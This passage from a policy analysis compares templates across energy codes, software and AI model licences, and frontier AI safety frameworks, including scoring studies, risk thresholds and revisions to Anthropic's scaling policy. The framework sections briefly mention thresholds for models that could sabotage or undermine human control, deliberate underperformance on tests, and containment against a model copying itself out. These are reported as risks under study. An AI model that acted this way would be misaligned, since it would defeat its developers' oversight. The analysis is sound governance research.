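Illinois shows why a ready-made text can matter to the strictest adopters as well as the weakest. *Site Energy Codes at Scale* (Sherman, Berry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois towns had long been free to write stricter energy codes for commercial buildings, but none did. A 2021 law required the state to write a stretch code for them. Each edition must lower the limit on energy use in new buildings. The limit for homes falls from 50 per cent of the level under the 2006 model code to 25 per cent in the edition due at the end of 2032. Evanston became the first town to adopt the stretch code in February 2025. Other interested towns decided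 to wait for the second edition, because the first would soon be out of date and they didn't want to retrain their inspectors twice.

Towns also seem to prefer stricter rules that come from the publisher of the standard. In 2025 the council of Howard County, Maryland, considered eight amendments to its energy code and adopted six. Some members were uneasy about amendments that weren't among the International Code Council's optional appendices, because they thought such text had received less scrutiny and would be harder to enforce. The county council adopted an appendix with stricter requirements for commercial buildings without heat pumps, though it exempted restaurants. It rejected a residential amendment based on a text from RMI, an energy research group. This is one county's decision, but it suggests that a drafter can help adopters who want stricter rules by including tougher options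 in the template.

The publishers of the main model energy codes are now moving some of their tougher provisions into separate documents. The International Code Council has decided that its 2030 energy code should only match the efficiency of the 2027 edition. Provisions such as wiring new buildings for solar panels will go into an "expanded" code. Sherman and colleagues point out that more than half of US states adopt a model energy code by naming it in their own rules, and that many limit their own amendments. A state law that names the main code arguably doesn't cover the expanded one, so some states may be unable to adopt the higher tier.

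Courts can also strike down local rules. In 2019 Berkeley, California, banned gas connections in new buildings. The state's restaurant association sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that federal law on energy efficiency overrode the ban. The court narrowed its opinion in January 2024, which may leave room for other approaches. But some local governments now cite the risk of a lawsuit as a reason to delay or avoid even rules that don't ban gas.

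State legislatures, including those of North Carolina and California, have gone further by freezing the rules. Sherman and colleagues describe California's law, Assembly Bill 130, as the less restrictive of the two. Under it, a city that had already adopted stricter rules can generally keep them, while a neighbour that was still drafting the same rules may have to wait until 2031. Cities that want stricter rules and expect a freeze therefore have a reason to act early. Fear of a lawsuit can have the opposite effect by persuading cities to let another go first.

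### Permissive, copyleft and behavioural-use licences

A software licence sets out what other people may do with a program. Most authors copy a standard text instead of writing their own, so the popular licences are among the most widely used templates in the world.

A permissive licence, such as the MIT or Apache licence, lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they pass on the licence text and the author's copyright notice. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, so that later users keep the same freedoms.

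A behavioural-use licence, often called a RAIL (Responsible AI License), forbids particular uses, such as weapons or harassment. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) added such restrictions to the Apache licence as an example. Following the GPL, they also required anyone who passes the software on to pass on the restrictions.

The three types of licence should not be ranked from low to high. The GPL places more conditions on people who reuse a program than the MIT licence does, in order to keep the program free for everyone. A RAIL licence restricts how people may use the software, and many open-source programmers reject it on principle because they believe people should be free to run software for any purpose. Someone who chooses the MIT licence may be careless about misuse, or may have thought hard about it and decided that a licence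 is the wrong way to prevent it.

Strict licences also differ from strict safety frameworks in that they bind the people who receive a model, while a framework binds the company that wrote it. The author of a strict licence loses some potential users, but licences are poor evidence on whether companies will restrain themselves. They are better evidence on whether people choose strict terms when easier ones are offered alongside them, and on whether those terms are kept when the work is passed on.

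### The shift to MIT and Apache

Copyleft licences once dominated open-source software, partly because very popular projects such as Linux used them. According to RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026), a survey by a software analyst firm, permissive licences overtook them sometime between 2014 and 2017. Permissive licences made up 82 per cent of one large sample in 2022 and 73 per cent in 2025. The apparent fall may be due to small recent samples, since data on published software packages show no such change.

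In mid-2013, the code-hosting site GitHub tried to make licensing easier by launching a website that explained the options and adding a menu of licences that featured MIT, Apache and the GPL. GitHub reported in 2015 that the share of new projects with a licence had jumped when the menu appeared, but this didn't reverse a longer decline in that share. Only about 20 per cent of projects had a licence over the site's history. The mix of licences hardly changed. MIT had about 45 per cent of licensed projects in 2015, the two main versions of the GPL had 22 per cent between them, and Apache had 11 per cent.

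GitHub's menu therefore seems to have helped people who had no licence without drawing many others away from the GPL, which is roughly what the hopeful view of templates predicts. The evidence only compares the periods before and after the menu, but the timing of the jump makes other explanations less likely.

A default can influence people's choices more than a list of options does. The setup tool for npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, used to fill in a permissive licence called ISC unless the programmer changed it. ISC is now 31 times as common in a collection of published packages, mostly from npm, as it is on GitHub. Few of those programmers probably compared ISC with the alternatives.

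Demanding licences haven't disappeared. The software companies Elastic and Redis tried licences too restrictive to count as open source, then returned to open source with the AGPL, a strict copyleft licence. RedMonk found that the kind of licence they gave up is too rare to measure reliably, although a few important projects still use one.

AI developers show a similar preference for standard open-source licences. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Almost 70 per cent had no licence. More than two thirds of the rest had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition of open source. Apache was about 2.5 times as common as MIT, and the next most common family was OpenRAIL, the version of RAIL for open release.

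However, people sometimes use a standard licence's name for different terms. Some models from Kimi and Mistral carry a "Modified MIT License" that is stricter than the MIT template. RedMonk considers it neither MIT nor open source because of the changes. Other people put an Apache label on models derived from Meta's Llama, which Llama's licence doesn't allow. A drafter that wants its template's name to guarantee minimum terms must therefore stop people from using the name for other terms.

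### Which restrictions developers add

A free website that generates RAIL licences for AI already combines a fixed core with optional additions, much as METR could do with its template. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Users choose research-only, proprietary or open release, then specify whether the licence covers a model, source code or an application. Every licence contains ten mandatory clauses, including bans on weapons, discrimination and imitating a real person without consent, and users can add any of 15 optional clauses.

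People created 308 licences between 13 March 2024 and 16 May 2025, not counting obvious tests. McDuff and colleagues reported how many included each optional clause.

| What the optional clause forbids | Share of licences |
|---|---|
| Deliberately deceiving or misleading others | 25% |
| Defaming, harassing or exploiting others | 24% |
| Breaking any law | 23% |
| Harassment, threats or bullying | 21% |
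| Spreading personal information that can harm someone | 20% |
| Malware | 19% |
| Discrimination in jobs, credit, housing and other essentials | 18% |
| Publishing machine-made content without saying so | 18% |
| Damaging a person's reputation | 18% |
| Building military or nuclear weapons | 17% |
| Academic dishonesty | 17% |
| Military surveillance | 16% |
| Activities that risk death or injury, or involve controlled substances | 14% |
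| Medical advice that no human has checked | 14% |
| Promoting violence or inflicting bodily harm | 13% |

These percentages add up to 277, so the average licence had about 2.8 of the 15 optional clauses. Half of the users customised their clauses, and if only they added any, they added about five or six each. The fixed core therefore didn't stop a large minority from adding clauses, but no single addition became common.

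The low figures may not mean developers were lax. Many of the optional clauses overlap with the core, so a developer whose licence already forbids "weaponry or warfare" gains little from a second ban on military weapons. McDuff and colleagues suggest that users left out the clauses on bodily harm because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing any. Users also added more restrictions to models than to source code, which suggests many of them thought about what they were licensing.

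The ten core clauses appear in every licence only because the tool doesn't let anyone remove them. A developer who dislikes them can choose another licence, and most developers do. Among almost 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face, 12.1 per cent had behavioural-use terms and 61.5 per cent had a standard open-source licence. Earlier research put the behavioural-use share above 20 per cent around the end of 2023, so it may have fallen, although the two studies may have counted differently.

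Some important developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. DeepSeek released its V3 model with restrictions and its next well-known model, R1, under the MIT licence. The image generator Stable Diffusion started with restrictions, switched to an open-source licence, and then returned to restrictions. McDuff and colleagues think developers hesitate partly because no court has tested these clauses.

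### What happens when a model changes hands

Developers often build new models by adapting old ones, so researchers can check whether the new developer keeps the original licence. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 15 per cent of the 320,065 cases where both the original model and its adaptation had a known licence.

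The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one, and 84 per cent did. Licences written for particular commercial models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, were mostly near the top, along with several RAIL licences. Apache was lower down, and the GPL was close to the bottom. Gemma's licence requires people to pass on its terms with any adapted model, yet when adapted models changed licence, they most often moved to Apache or MIT.

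This is a drift towards open-source terms, but not simply towards fewer duties, since the GPL imposes more duties than MIT does. The 15 per cent figure also means that most adapted models kept their original licence. It covers permissive and restrictive originals together, so it doesn't show how often restrictions survived.

Laufer and colleagues found a similar pattern in model cards, which describe what a model can do and what its risks are. Almost every model with a known family has a card, though it may be only a few characters long. But an adapted model's card is on average about half as long as the original's, and about 30 per cent of adapted models have cards that include the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Software for adapting models can write these cards.

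An automatic template has probably helped to make model cards nearly universal in these families, but many of the cards contain little that anyone wrote for the specific model. This is the clearest case in AI of a template spreading the form of a safety document faster than its content. Sparse cards don't prove that developers were careless, since a small change to a well-documented model may need only a short card because readers can look up the original.

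Restrictions survive much less often when programmers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence data on about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models, then found 136,375 GitHub projects that used the more popular models. Only 0.4 per cent of links from a model with an AI-specific licence led to a project with the same kind of licence. In 35.5 per cent of all links from a model to an application, the application had a permissive licence that left out the model's restrictions.

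Jewitt and colleagues treat the 35.5 per cent as violations, but the 0.4 per cent does not measure how many people obey the rules. AI licences commonly let a programmer license an application's own code differently, provided the model's original terms come with it. A programmer may also have respected the restrictions without copying them. The figures still show that someone who downloads such an application will often see only a permissive licence, and may never learn that the model inside it has forbidden uses.

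### Convenience, compatibility or weak enforcement

These losses may happen because passing on restrictions takes effort, because the restrictions might conflict with other licences in the same project, or because people who drop them rarely get caught.

Compatibility matters in some cases. The Allen Institute for AI first released its Dolma dataset with use restrictions, then switched to a more open licence. According to McDuff and colleagues, this enabled it to release the OLMo models trained on that data under Apache. But outright conflict between licences explains few of the cases in which applications lost stricter terms. In 2025, Jewitt and colleagues tested a program that recommends licences. For 86.4 per cent of the conflicts, it found at least one licence that would have satisfied every component, so at most about one conflict in seven was unavoidable. Programmers may still have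 preferred MIT or Apache because their colleagues and lawyers know them, which is the kind of network benefit that keeps standard contract clauses in use.

Weak enforcement makes it easier to ignore a restriction. McDuff and colleagues found that tools for detecting forbidden uses are "severely lacking", and a university group or small company can hardly track every copy of its model. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure for openness outweighs the fear of legal action. But weak enforcement explains only why people can drop a term safely, not why they want to or why some of them replace it with the GPL, which has demanding terms of its own.

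The best evidence for convenience comes from permissive licences, whose conditions are so light that hardly anyone could object to them. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether people met these conditions in 28,724 chains where a dataset, a model and an application all had MIT, Apache or a similar licence. The full licence text was missing from 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models. Only 5.75 per cent of applications kept the copyright notice of a model that had supplied one properly.

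Copying a notice takes almost no effort and doesn't conflict with any other licence, so neither incompatibility nor dislike of the terms can explain these omissions. Weak enforcement alone can't easily explain them either, because they were far more common on Hugging Face than on GitHub, although the same licences applied on both. The licence text and copyright notice were both present in 74.2 per cent of the applications on GitHub, but in only 3.2 per cent of the models on Hugging Face.

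A likely reason is that GitHub offers a menu of complete texts to insert when a programmer creates a licence file, while Hugging Face lets a developer declare a licence with a short label at the top of the model card and never add the text. The people who use the two sites also differ, and programmers have had longer to develop good habits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the menu. But the explanation fits the evidence from npm and from automatic model cards, where people mostly kept whatever the software gave them.

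GitHub's menu made the GPL as easy to choose as MIT, but programmers still chose MIT far more often, so convenience is not the only reason for their choices. Many people seem to prefer permissive terms when they choose deliberately, and to lose track of any terms when the software doesn't carry them forward.

A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights may count the use restrictions in its licence among its safeguards, but those restrictions are often no longer visible once somebody builds the model into another product. Stricter wording would do little about that. Software that copied the restrictions into every adapted model and application would probably do more, although it couldn't make anyone obey them.

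## How alike frontier safety frameworks have become

Frontier safety frameworks now have much the same headings but differ widely in how much they commit each company to do. In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked the twelve published policies for nine elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and nine cover when or how often the company will test its models. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven cover how hard testers should push a model to reveal its full ability.

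The twelve policies contain 89 of a possible 108 elements (nine per policy). Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine elements, while Cohere has four.

Some of the gaps are in things the companies had already promised to do. All twelve signed the Seoul commitments, the nearest thing they had to a common minimum, and so agreed to set thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they couldn't keep below them. Yet METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Only the six companies with complete sets have conditions for halting both development and deployment. Of the other six, Amazon, Naver and xAI cover only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA cover only development, and Cohere covers neither.

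Four companies joined the original sixteen signatories after the summit, and METR counted published policies from twelve of the twenty. That count is a year old, and the number may have risen because California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

The policies also overlap in the dangers they cover. Eleven include biological or chemical weapons and ten include cyberattacks, but only six include the automation of AI research, and only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation. METR also notes that Cohere and NVIDIA focus more on risks in particular uses, such as discriminatory decisions, than on catastrophes, and that Magic and xAI rely on numerical test scores much more than the others do.

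### How much the frameworks promise

METR recorded whether an element was present, so a vague sentence could count as much as ten detailed pages. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to measure how detailed the frameworks were by turning the risk management system of Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, even if only in words.

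They scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, for a total of 780 scores. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, two others checked the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for every score. They weighted some criteria more heavily than others, but the four groups of criteria count equally towards the total. The table shows their results, in per cent, beside the number of elements METR found.

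| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | Overall score | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34 | 49 | 41 | 26 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33 | 35 | 38 | 32 | 28 |
| G42 | 9 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 17 | 18 |
| Meta | 9 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20 | 12 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18 | 25 | 28 | 7 | 13 |
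| Amazon | 8 | 18 | 21 | 23 | 11 | 16 |
| xAI | 6 | 16 | 16 | 5 | 22 | 21 |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16 | 23 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Magic | 7 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Naver | 5 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Median | – | 18 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 17 |
| Peer ceiling | – | 54 | 75 | 54 | 47 | 39 |

The six companies with all nine elements on METR's list score between 18 and 34 per cent of the available marks. Microsoft, one of the six, scores less than a fifth. Companies with fewer elements mostly score lower, but the number of elements is a poor guide to how much a company has promised.

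Very different frameworks can also get similar total scores. Microsoft's and xAI's totals are two points apart, but xAI scores 22 per cent for identifying risks and 5 per cent for treating them, while Microsoft scores 7 and 28 per cent.

Policies can cover the same topic without making similar commitments, and the timing of tests shows this most clearly. METR found that nine policies address it. But when Stelling and colleagues looked for a stated interval between tests, seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less, so at least four of METR's nine policies must contain very little detail on it. Anthropic got full marks for setting both a fixed period and an amount of added computing power. Naver, which ranked near the bottom overall, got 90 per cent for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

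All twelve companies also address accountability, but seven scored zero on internal audit and eight on having an executive responsible for risk. None promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference. Most commitments to pause are discretionary, and the company's executives usually make the final decision.

The companies make firmer promises about who decides whether to release a model and on what basis. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent in this area.

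### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table gives the score an imaginary company would get if, on every criterion, it adopted the best practice found at any of its peers. The example below shows the calculation for three invented companies and three equally weighted criteria.

| | Risk committee | Outside audit | Test schedule | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
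| Company B | 10 | 75 | 50 | 45 |
| Company C | 0 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Peer ceiling | 90 | 75 | 75 | 80 |

The ceiling is the average of the highest numbers in each of the three columns. It is 30 points above the best company's score, and one of the three numbers comes from the weakest company.

In the study, the peer ceiling is 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. Copying the best single framework, Anthropic's, would raise a typical company's score from 18 to 34 per cent. To gain the other 20 points, the company would have to combine passages from several frameworks. A template drafter could do that once for everybody, and the result would score well above any framework in the study. This is probably the study's best argument for a shared text.

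The figure makes the industry look somewhat better than it is, because a maximum reflects scorers' generous mistakes as well as good practice. Suppose twelve companies had identical frameworks that deserved 25 per cent on every criterion, and the scorers mistakenly gave 50 one time in ten. At least one of the twelve would get a 50 on about 72 per cent of the criteria. The peer ceiling would then be about 43 per cent, even though no company could improve by copying another. Checking every score for consistency should have reduced such errors, but some of the gap between 18 and 54 is probably noise.

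The gap is widest in governance, at 55 points, followed by 33 for treating risks, 31 for identifying them and 22 for analysing them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow risk committees and auditors from banks and nuclear operators, which have had them for decades, while nobody yet has good methods for setting a tolerable level of AI risk or showing that a model stays below it. If so, a template could do most for governance and much less for risk analysis, where even the peer ceiling is only 39 per cent.

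Stelling and colleagues treat Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as frontier developers, but other companies score highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42 has a risk committee of named executives and promises an outside audit every year. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Microsoft makes designated senior executives responsible for particular risks.

These companies may have more experience of ordinary corporate governance, though the large ones don't score consistently well on it. Stelling and colleagues suggest, less flatteringly, that ambitious promises are easier to publish when a company is under less pressure to carry them out. For example, an annual audit of a model nobody thinks is dangerous is cheap and unlikely to delay anything.

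### Thresholds for cyberattacks, weapons and AI research

The thresholds determine when most of the other promises begin to apply, so differences in their wording matter more than differences elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues compared the three leading companies' wording in July 2026, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already revised the versions that comparison used. The table paraphrases the newer texts, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version). The third column is from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version).

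| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, lower level | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| Cyberattacks, upper level | None | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new attacks on hardened targets |
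| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives novices meaningful help to make known ones |
| Biological and chemical weapons, upper level | Replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | None | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people |
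| Faster AI research | Doubles the rate of AI progress | Makes progress "substantially" faster than historical rates | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Anterola and colleagues judge that Google DeepMind's only level for cyberattacks and OpenAI's lower one describe roughly the same harm, large attacks on defended targets. But OpenAI decides whether a model has reached its level by what the model can do, while Google DeepMind considers how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI.

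To answer Google DeepMind's question, a company has to estimate how many attacks there will be, how often they will succeed and what each success will cost. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 5 per cent, the expected harm rises by $30 million, to $50 million. The company must then decide whether an extra $30 million is "severe". A model could easily reach OpenAI's threshold even if its developer, using Google DeepMind's wording, judged the added harm too small to count as severe.

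Anterola and colleagues did a calculation of this kind for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They estimated that ordinary public access would add about $68 billion a year in harm, nearly three quarters of it from low-skill crime such as phishing. Most of the inputs are their own guesses, and they left out the help AI gives defenders, so the dollar figure is a weak forecast. But it does suggest how far two honest readers of Google DeepMind's threshold could disagree about the same model.

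OpenAI's upper level for cyberattacks calls for further steps when a model reaches it, and the other two companies have no equivalent written threshold. This difference began to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

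The three companies are most alike at the lower level for biological and chemical weapons, where all of them worry about a model that lets people without much expertise or money build a weapon. But they differ on the baseline. OpenAI measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, while Anthropic names no baseline for this level.

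The companies have also made different decisions under these thresholds. Anthropic has treated its threshold as crossed since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, and OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. These were different models, so the decisions may all be right, but the thresholds are worded too loosely for an outsider to check.

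At the upper level, Anthropic and OpenAI have arguably moved further apart. Anthropic's earlier threshold was a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally. In May, Anthropic reworded it to match the danger it had in mind more closely. The threshold is now whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. OpenAI's threshold instead concerns an expert who already has the skills and wants to go further.

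Google DeepMind has no upper level here. In April 2026 it added a level below its existing one, for attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm". In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomes the earlier warning but points out that the company doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

For AI research, all three companies watch for a jump in the speed of progress, but they use different baselines. OpenAI uses 2024, and Google DeepMind refers only to "historical rates". Anthropic now requires progress to reach double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, or double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, whichever is higher. If the expected rate were 10 points a year on some index and the fastest past rate were 14, progress would have to reach 28 points a year to cross the threshold.

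Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a separate test for full automation. Anthropic's applies when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Google DeepMind's applies when a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost as the team. A model that could do all this work at three times the human cost would meet Anthropic's test but probably not Google DeepMind's.

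Anthropic and Google DeepMind grew more alike in one respect in 2026, and both now have a level for models that might act against their developers. Anthropic's level covers widely trusted AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. Google DeepMind's covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company "cannot rule out" their undermining human control. OpenAI was already tracking related abilities in 2025, such as deliberately underperforming on tests.

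Similar thresholds can still lead to different safeguards. When a model speeds up AI research enough to cross the threshold, Google DeepMind recommends security at RAND's level 3. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry but does not promise to reach that level alone. Its own plan consists of ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and stronger internal testing.

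### Which of the three views fits

Of the three views, this pattern best fits the view that templates spread form more than substance. Samadi, an independent writer, describes the result as a shared "documentary grammar" in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (2026).

A common floor would be a level that every adopter reaches, and the companies don't all make even the basic commitments to set thresholds and to stop when safeguards fail. There is still some support for the hopeful view, since no company had a framework before September 2023 and even Cohere's 8 per cent is more than nothing.

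If a template were acting as a ceiling, we would expect companies to cluster right at its standard, as green builders do at the thresholds between LEED tiers. Five companies score between 16 and 20 per cent, but they earn their points in different places, which suggests coincidence more than a common target. Anthropic and OpenAI score well above them. These scores cover only one point in time, and we can't tell from them whether Anthropic and OpenAI would have promised more without a published reference text. SaferAI's earlier ratings, from 2024, don't help much, because SaferAI also gave credit for other documents, such as research papers and the reports that accompany new models.

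The scores have weaknesses that matter for all three views. The criteria come from industries that learned from decades of accidents, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. A score of 34 per cent doesn't mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. Some criteria require things that may not be possible yet, such as a measurable limit on the risk from a kind of model nobody has built. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check.

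The criteria also reward a clear process whether or not it is a good one. A company gets credit for a precise threshold even if it is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

More importantly, the scores measure only what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. A company may also do more than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues score Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Both rankings could be right, since Meta wrote more specific commitments on some points, such as the scenarios it wants to prevent.

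The scores are also out of date for at least two companies. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The new policy adds a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, but drops earlier commitments, so Anthropic's score could rise or fall. Google DeepMind's April revision recommends stronger security against the theft of models that could help attackers, which might earn the company a few points. Its governance score of 12 per cent would probably change little. The revision adds a section on governance, but according to the GovAI post, that section doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when staff disagree.

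### Why the frameworks look alike

A template is only one of several things that could have given twelve companies' frameworks similar headings. The law came too late to explain most of the resemblance, since METR had already counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, before the EU finished its code of practice or California passed SB 53. Some companies may have written with the EU's drafts in mind. In the United States, though, much of the influence seems to have run from the companies to the legislators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that "mirror industrial practice" became law, while the more demanding ones failed.

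The law may even allow the main frameworks to become less alike. Anthropic published a separate document to comply with SB 53, and the GovAI post reports that OpenAI has also written one to meet its legal obligations. Companies that meet their legal duties in a separate document have less need to keep their main framework in a standard form.

Shared advisers best explain the case of G42. METR and SaferAI both helped with its framework, which ranked third, ahead of Google DeepMind's and Meta's. This gives some support to the idea that outside help can lift a company with little experience of its own. However, the people who scored the framework worked at SaferAI, as they disclose, and took their criteria from a system that SaferAI researchers designed, so a high score was to be expected. There is no comparable evidence of shared advisers for most of the other companies.

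The companies also face the same dangers, which is probably why almost all of them include biological weapons. Shared dangers explain the rest of the list less well. Amazon and Microsoft cover the risk of AI speeding up their research, but Meta and G42 do not, though they could presumably use AI in the same way. Cohere deliberately left out some risks because it considered the studies of them still immature. Shared dangers also don't explain why nearly all the companies chose to test models and add safeguards as the models become more capable. A company worried about weapons could instead have promised a fixed budget for safety, or an outside veto over each release.

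Imitation explains that choice more easily. Anthropic has said it meant its policy as an example from which others might "draw inspiration". Google DeepMind acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that it was influenced by the British government's *Emerging processes*, a METR page, policy documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The footnote is the most direct evidence that a leading developer draws on reference texts, though it doesn't show which passages came from which source.

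Anthropic's more unusual commitments mostly haven't spread along with its headings, which suggests that other companies didn't copy it closely. Anthropic has a named officer responsible for its policy, with a say over training and release decisions. Eight of the other eleven companies scored zero for having such an officer. Anthropic also reports to a trust outside its board of directors, and ten companies scored zero for having such an oversight body. Its peers adopted the general method of thresholds and safeguards, which lets each company decide how much to promise, but they were much slower to adopt the parts that give someone the standing to object.

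## What has happened to commitments stricter than the common practice

Anthropic's peers were slow to copy its stricter commitments, and Anthropic has since given up some of them. It originally promised to pause training, but by July 2026, after eight revisions, it promised to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have also loosened parts of their frameworks. Companies have become stricter mainly in what they disclose about their models' risks and who they let check those disclosures.

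### Anthropic's promises, version by version

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as PC Gamer recalled when the promise disappeared. In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic committed more directly and publicly "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

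Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, dated February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote about these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
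| Pausing | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay promised only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if it lags behind competitors that all have strong safeguards |
| Security | Guard against theft and against a model escaping | Guard mainly against theft, with sophisticated insiders excluded from May 2025 | Keep at least the existing protections, and recommend more for the whole industry |
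| Regular checks | Full tests at least every three months | Full tests at least every six months | A public risk report every three to six months |
| AI that speeds up AI research | No threshold | From March 2025, two thresholds, the lower one for automating entry-level research | One threshold, for replacing all its researchers or doubling the pace of progress |

Anthropic changed the testing interval after missing a deadline. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area it hadn't designed the tests to show the sixfold buffer its policy required between current models and dangerous ones. Version 2.0 of the policy doubled the interval and dropped the buffer. Anthropic said that the old deadline had pushed staff to test often rather than well, and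 that nobody could yet estimate the buffer reliably. Both reasons are plausible, and the company reported its own failures, but one lesson it drew was that its policies needed "more flexibility".

Anthropic's security promises also became narrower. A critical post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, pointed out that version 2.0 replaced "containment", which covered a model copying itself out of the company's control, with security against theft. Version 2.2 then excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that security at the third safety level had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely to cause this than an employee stealing the weights. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first applied this level to a model.

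Anthropic's commitment on cyberattacks was only a placeholder. In version 2.2 of its policy, the company acknowledged that AI cyberattack abilities could pose serious risks, but described the threshold and the safeguards as "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the threshold or the safeguards. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that cyberattacks were also missing from the main dangers in the company's August 2026 assessment.

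### The case for dropping the unconditional pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the 2026 rewrite. First, it had hoped that tests would show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Yet a long laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high, and more powerful models came out before such trials finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards needed for more capable models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

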